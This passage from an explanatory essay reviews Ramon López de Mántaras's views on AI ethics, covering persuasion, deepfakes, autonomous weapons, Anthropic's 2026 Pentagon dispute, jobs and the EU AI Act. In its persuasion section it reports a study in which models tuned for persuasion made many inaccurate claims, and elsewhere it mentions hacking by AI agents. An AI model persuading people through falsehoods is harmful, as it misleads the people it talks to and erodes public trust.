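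By 2023 his main worry was machines that pose as people. In *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence*, he endorses Daniel Dennett's argument against "counterfeit people". Forging money is a crime because it damages trust in all money, and Dennett considers forging people at least as serious. If the members of a society could not tell real people from fake ones, it would no longer be a society. An artificial person cannot answer for what it says, so Dennett blames its makers.

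The largest test of AI persuasion so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. A conversation with a model persuaded people considerably more than reading a message it had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, added little. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and telling the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence increased it by up to 27 percent.

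The version the researchers optimised most for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful. The models persuaded mainly by offering many claims that sounded relevant, so these findings support López de Mántaras's concern about disinformation more than his concern about manipulation by psychological tricks.

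One objection is that the participants were paid to have these conversations. A campaign would have to get voters to argue with a chatbot for several minutes, and the voters it most wants to reach may close the window. This seriously limits political chatbots that people have to seek out, but it limits an assistant they already consult every day much less.

Dennett's argument also suggests that the harm comes from the disguise, so a label would remove much of it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, with about 1,600 Americans who read messages on public policy. Most of those who saw a label saying that an AI had written the message believed the label, but the message persuaded them just as much as it did people who saw no label. A label still tells people whom they are dealing with, which matters for trust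 between people, but it is a poor defence against a convincing falsehood.

López de Mántaras also told Sales that the day will come when a court cannot use a video of someone committing a crime, because nobody will be able to tell whether it is genuine. He thought this could destroy social coexistence and even democracy. In September 2025 a Californian judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The fake was easy to spot because the witness's face barely moved and the clip looped, but better fakes will be harder to detect.

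Still, his prediction is probably too strong. Courts have long dealt with forged documents and retouched photographs, and they usually want someone to testify where a recording came from. A shop's security footage can remain good evidence even when anyone can fake its contents, provided the camera is known and there is a record of who has handled the file. An anonymous clip from a bystander's phone will lose much more of its value, which will hurt people who film abuses by the police or the army and are afraid to give their names.

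Guilty people may also gain from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when it was reported in text, but mostly not when it was shown on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so people may now be more willing to doubt video.

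### Lethal autonomous weapons

In 2020 López de Mántaras wrote that using AI to develop autonomous weapons would be even worse than using it for face recognition or parole, because it would leave key decisions to "stupid artefacts". In 2023 he cited these weapons as the extreme case in which many experts want a ban.

The military case for autonomy starts with radio jamming. An ordinary drone is useless once it loses contact with its pilot, and both sides in Ukraine constantly jam the signal. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that drones able to steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually flown drones. In most of these attacks a person has already chosen the target, so the drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon in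 the strict sense. But making a drone that can find a tank, rather than just follow a chosen one, mostly requires a change in software, and an army under pressure has good reasons to make that change.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) also made a moral case for such weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and feels no fear or desire for revenge. This directly challenges López de Mántaras, who in 2020 condemned autonomous weapons for their stupidity. If that were the only objection, a sufficiently discriminating weapon would be acceptable. His claim that only people are moral agents gives him a better argument, because it still applies when the weapon works perfectly. Someone has to answer for a killing, and a commander who released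 a weapon hours earlier, without knowing whom it would attack, can answer for it only in a limited sense.

He applies the same idea outside war. Villarreal (2026), in *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, reports that he was at a press briefing in September 2026 where Spanish specialists discussed the recent hacking by AI agents. According to Agencia SINC, the science news service that published Villarreal's article, the specialists wanted people to call these hacks "cybercrimes" and hold the developers legally responsible.

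No treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons is in force. Escriña (2025), in *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas*, blames rivalry between the great powers for the gap in international rules. Government experts have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their current mandate is to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, and they were due to report to the convention's review conference that November. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block the result. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, passed a resolution on the subject by 156 votes to five. The United States and Russia voted against it.

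Spain hosted a separate summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. The head of the Spanish armed forces said there that AI must be "an enabler, not a substitute for human responsibility", according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an “ethical component”* (2026). Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the non-binding closing declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

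Keeping a person in charge of each attack may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each human target picked out by an AI system in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account. Because a person approved every strike, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, and a ban limited to fully autonomous weapons would not cover systems like it. Villar warns in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, an essay of April 2026, that a human in the loop can give such systems an illusion of legitimacy.

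### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought publicly over two of López de Mántaras's red lines. Anthropic's contract with the department barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of American citizens. The department wanted these restrictions removed, and on 26 February the company refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 5 March, as the CSIC researcher Fernando Aguiar recounts, the department declared Anthropic "a risk", a designation it normally reserves for suppliers with ties to hostile states. Anthropic went to court.

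In *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business called the refusal noteworthy because it suggested that at least one large developer was trying to set limits on what it would do. In the interview three months later, however, López de Mántaras named Anthropic as an example of companies that present themselves as ethical but practise "ethic washing", or using talk of ethics as decoration.

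He has some grounds for this. Anthropic's limits are much narrower than his. They protected American citizens from mass surveillance, but not foreigners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence. This is close to López de Mántaras's argument of 2020. Claude had been available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir since late 2024. El hilo cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which more than 80 people died.

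But ethics washing usually means advertising principles without giving anything up for them, and Anthropic lost its government business over its principles. A company that cared only about appearances could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as Peirano says others in the industry did. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic holds real principles that permit much of what López de Mántaras would forbid.

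### Work

In 2018 Steels and López de Mántaras cited studies from Catalonia and Germany in which automation had raised total employment, and they expected AI to change the nature of jobs more than their number. In the Covid interview, López de Mántaras said that machines could take over routine manual work and routine intellectual work, such as searching legal databases or writing standard news stories, but would do badly in unforeseen situations. He thought employers should not replace a person with a machine for profit alone. He made an exception for fully self-driving cars, which he expected to save thousands of lives.

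Total employment can stay level while the kinds of jobs available and the people hired for them change. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017), in *German robots*, found that each industrial robot in Germany had eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Factories rarely dismissed existing workers and instead hired fewer young people.

Something similar may be happening with generative AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The fall remained when the researchers compared workers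 within the same company, so it does not simply reflect bad years for technology firms.

Other studies find almost no effect on jobs or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbots had not changed their pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of American occupations had not shifted unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

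These results conflict less than they seem to, because a drop in entry-level hiring in a few occupations barely changes an average over all workers. They suggest that the 2018 reassurance was right about workers overall up to 2025 but too optimistic about beginners. They are a weak guide to the next few years, though, because most of the data come from when AI could do much less.

By 2023 López de Mántaras was talking about the low-paid workers who label data for generative AI. He told Sales that there are millions of them in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan, that they earn 50 euro cents an hour, and that some of their work is unpaid. He concluded that AI is "neither so intelligent nor so artificial".

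Reporters have documented conditions close to these. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour. In the same year, Tan and Cabato of the *Washington Post* found that the platform Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments to workers in the Philippines. Some of this work now pays much better, though that does not help these workers. As models improved, developers began to pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than 85 dollars an hour on average.

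In the 2026 interview he defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He says that they opposed "a future built without counting them", not the future itself, and that progress is never neutral. The usual objection, that the machines they broke eventually made everyone richer, including the descendants of weavers, is true, but most of the Luddites died before that happened. The economic historian Robert Allen showed in *Engels' pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

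## What does he want governments, companies and schools to do?

López de Mántaras's demands have become much tougher. In 2017 he wanted AI developers to accept a code of conduct and Europe to spend more on AI. By 2026 he wanted governments to break up the largest technology companies.

### The Barcelona Declaration

Luc Steels presented the Barcelona Declaration on 8 March 2017, at the end of a two-day meeting in Barcelona's CosmoCaixa science museum. He and López de Mántaras had brought together AI researchers from several European countries, along with a political scientist, a constitutional lawyer and the city's technology commissioner. Most of them signed the declaration.

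Other codes already existed. In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, the two organisers explain that the debate had taken place mainly in English-speaking countries, and that social scientists, lawyers and consultants had dominated it. They wanted to give European developers a voice. The declaration makes eight points:

1. **Scope:** it covers both knowledge-based and data-driven AI.
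2. **Investment:** Europe should spend far more on permanent laboratories, engineers, new companies and open resources in its own languages.
3. **Prudence:** people who apply AI should know its limits and what data or expertise it needs.
4. **Reliability:** a European agency, or a network of national ones, should test AI systems before they come into widespread use.
5. **Accountability:** people affected by a decision should get an explanation they can understand and be able to challenge it.
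6. **Identity:** it should always be clear whether a person or a machine is communicating, and who is responsible for the machine.
7. **Autonomy:** clear rules should limit what autonomous systems do and settle who is responsible when they fail.
8. **Human knowledge:** people should go on learning and practising their own expertise.

The demand for explanations is the strictest, because developers would have to meet it before deployment. By the declaration's own account, techniques for explaining neural networks were in their infancy, so in 2017 the rule would have kept deep learning out of decisions on loans, insurance, taxes and parole. The organisers' summary of the meeting, B·Debate's *Inteligencia artificial* (2017), quotes the computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who disagreed, pointing out that people trust their brains all the time with no idea how they work. This is a good reply for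 a program that reads medical scans, since doctors can judge it by its record, but a weaker one for someone refused a loan, who wants to know whether this particular refusal was a mistake.

López de Mántaras wants independent testing because developers usually test data-driven AI on examples set aside from the data they have collected, and real-world conditions may differ from anything in that data. In *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he compared the test he wanted to a roadworthiness inspection for cars. He and Steels conceded in 2018 that certifying AI was still far from being as routine as certifying a refrigerator.

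In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that booked restaurant tables by telephone and said "uh" to sound human. After a backlash, Google promised that the program would identify itself. Steels and López de Mántaras suggested that the law should require every AI system to do the same.

They report that the declaration came up at a hearing in Brussels and at parliamentary hearings, including in the Belgian Senate. Francesca Rossi, who spoke at the Barcelona meeting, later joined the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI. But many organisations published similar principles in those years, so the declaration's resemblance to later European law is weak evidence that it influenced that law.

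### How much of it is now law?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

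| Demand of 2017 | Nearest rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what AI may do | Bans on nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work (Article 5) | February 2025 for eight; December 2026 for the ninth, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images |
| Machines must identify themselves | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and users of deepfakes must disclose them (Article 50) | August 2026; December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
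| Human control | People must be able to supervise, overrule and stop high-risk systems (Article 14) | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Testing before use | Providers must show that high-risk systems meet the requirements (Article 43) | The same two dates |

The rule on chatbots comes closest to the declaration, but it does not require a chatbot to reveal who is behind it. The rules on testing fall well short of it. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the company that makes the system will assess it. Spain has set up a national agency to supervise AI, but the agency does not inspect every system before release.

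The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, but this will have little effect until the postponed rules apply. Data protection law already gives them a similar right. An Austrian telephone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

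The Act largely leaves out the uses that López de Mántaras most wants to ban, because it exempts military and national security systems. It bans police from using live facial recognition, with exceptions for serious crimes. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt liability rules that treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker. These rules do not cover discrimination.

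Investment has grown the most. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, most of it private money.

### Did the EU give way to lobbying?

In the 2026 interview that Forgenex adapted, López de Mántaras said that the EU had yielded to the technology lobby and was "rolling out the red carpet" for it by delaying the AI law until 2027 and sparing companies from publishing their energy and water use.

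The first half of this charge is partly right. The duties that would protect job applicants and borrowers have been delayed by 16 months, but the bans were already in force when he spoke, and the transparency rules took effect on schedule in August.

The official reason is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. If the duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

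Lobbying very likely played a part too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. However, this pressure came from European companies as well as the American giants he blames, and industry did not get everything it wanted. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal weakened key protections, while the industry associations CCIA and DigitalEurope called it a missed opportunity to simplify further, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Lawmakers also replaced the Commission's plan to tie the delay to the readiness of the standards with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

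The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one of these. The EU's rules on catastrophic risk are therefore in force, while its rules on recruitment software do not yet apply. This seems to be because the Commission could point developers of general-purpose models to the code of practice instead of waiting for standards, rather than because talk of catastrophe has crowded out present harms.

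The second half of his charge is much stronger, although it concerns a different law. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to a European database. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had each proposed the same new article, which made the figures for each data centre confidential. The Commission's final text included it almost word for word, so the public sees only national totals. Several legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause breaches the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

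A Commission spokeswoman denied that it had copied the lobbyists, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). She said the Commission had used parts of their proposals but had always intended to protect business secrets. Sources close to the Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Even with the figures kept secret, only 36 percent of eligible data centres had reported.

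The Commission has since taken steps towards what he wants. In September 2026 it adopted a label that grades larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that it is also consulting on minimum standards until 14 December and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. The grades will help people compare data centres, but they measure efficiency rather than total consumption, so a huge data centre can earn a good grade and still strain the local water supply.

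### How much energy does AI use?

López de Mántaras put generative AI's consumption at "5 or 10% of the energy consumption of a large country". Official estimates support this figure only if it refers to the electricity used by all data centres. In a 2024 report for the US government, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. It projected a share of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

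AI servers used about 40 terawatt-hours of the 2023 total, not counting cooling, or about 1 percent of American electricity. The rest went to things like storage, video and business software. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy Americans use, so all their data centres together used roughly 1 percent of the country's energy.

His figure is therefore too high for AI alone in 2023, but the trend supports his point. The European Commission's *Energy performance of data centres* cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, more than double their recent consumption, mainly because of AI. Better figures would require the disclosure he asks for.

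### Bans, education and break-ups

By 2023 López de Mántaras was calling for bans on the most extreme uses of AI. In *Terminàlia parla amb... Ramon López de Mántaras i Badia*, an interview with a Catalan journal of terminology, he repeated Dennett's view that counterfeiting people should be a crime. The AI Act does not make this a crime, but a company that breaks its transparency rules faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

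He also wants universities to teach ethics to engineers and scientists, and schools to give the humanities more weight. There is little evidence that this would change much. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas. Those who had first read their profession's code of ethics answered much like those who had not. A university course may have more effect than reading a code, but engineers who take one still work for employers with their own aims. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

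This may be why he said in 2026 that governments must find the courage to force the technology giants to break up "so they lose power". The Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), a Spanish think tank, likewise says that a few mostly American corporations control the chips, cloud services, data and models, and that Europe risks becoming structurally dependent on them.

Courts have been reluctant to break up such companies. In September 2025, an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had earlier found that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He refused partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

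A break-up would also do little to protect companies that depend on OpenAI. López de Mántaras warns that companies which have handed all their software development to OpenAI's tools will be helpless if OpenAI raises its prices or its service fails. OpenAI is already a separate company, so splitting up Google would not change the position of OpenAI's customers. Being able to switch to a rival, or to a model they can download and run themselves, would protect them better. According to the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026), the Spanish government is instead buying stakes in leading small AI companies so that the giants do not absorb them.

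The better argument for breaking up large companies is that smaller ones would have less money to spend on influencing laws. But this argument is limited, because companies can still lobby together through associations such as DigitalEurope.

### Hybrid AI

López de Mántaras wants to combine machine learning with knowledge-based AI in hybrid systems, also called neuro-symbolic AI. Neural networks are good at recognising patterns in messy data, while programs that reason with written rules can show each step of their reasoning. A hybrid system for loans might use a network to read the applicant's documents, then apply written rules to decide. The bank could then explain which rule led to a refusal, although the network might still have misread a document.

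Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, presented in 2024, shows how well this can work. A rule-based program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a solution, a language model adds an extra point or line, and the program runs again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best previous method.

This success also counts against his complaint that the big technology providers "do not want to change", since Google, one of those providers, built the system. The advantage of using a separate rule-based program did not last. In July 2025 another Google system reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without one, working entirely in ordinary language.

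Hybrids now look most useful for checking. Language models found the AI-written proofs of 2026, for example, and the proof checker Lean verified them. To check everyday knowledge, someone has to write the rules first. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing them for common sense in 1984, and after nearly four decades and millions of entries his Cyc project had come nowhere near general AI.

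### Would strict rules hold Europe back?

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed the problem. On this view, Europe has protected itself from technology that it will have to buy from others. Casanovas (2025), who works at López de Mántaras's institute, calls the choice between regulation and innovation false in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*. The Barcelona Declaration likewise called for both rules and money.

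Regulation cannot be the original cause of Europe's weakness in AI, because according to the declaration Europe already lagged behind in investment in 2017, seven years before the Act. But rules can still make matters worse. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

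Strict rules may strengthen the large companies López de Mántaras wants to weaken, because those companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over millions of customers, which a start-up cannot do. The best answer is to make the duties heavier for larger companies. The 2026 amendments do a little of this by extending small firms' existing concessions to somewhat larger ones.

### Can rules stop people who ignore them?

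Steels and López de Mántaras admitted in 2018 that no set of rules can prevent malicious use by "unscrupulous actors". Laws against fraud do not prevent all fraud either, but they are still worth having. Many of the harms López de Mántaras lists come from banks, employers and ministries, which regulators can find and courts can order to pay.

Rules on labelling are more vulnerable, because a fraudster can leave the label off. They may even help the fraudster, by making an unlabelled fake look more genuine when honest companies label their AI-generated videos. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without them.
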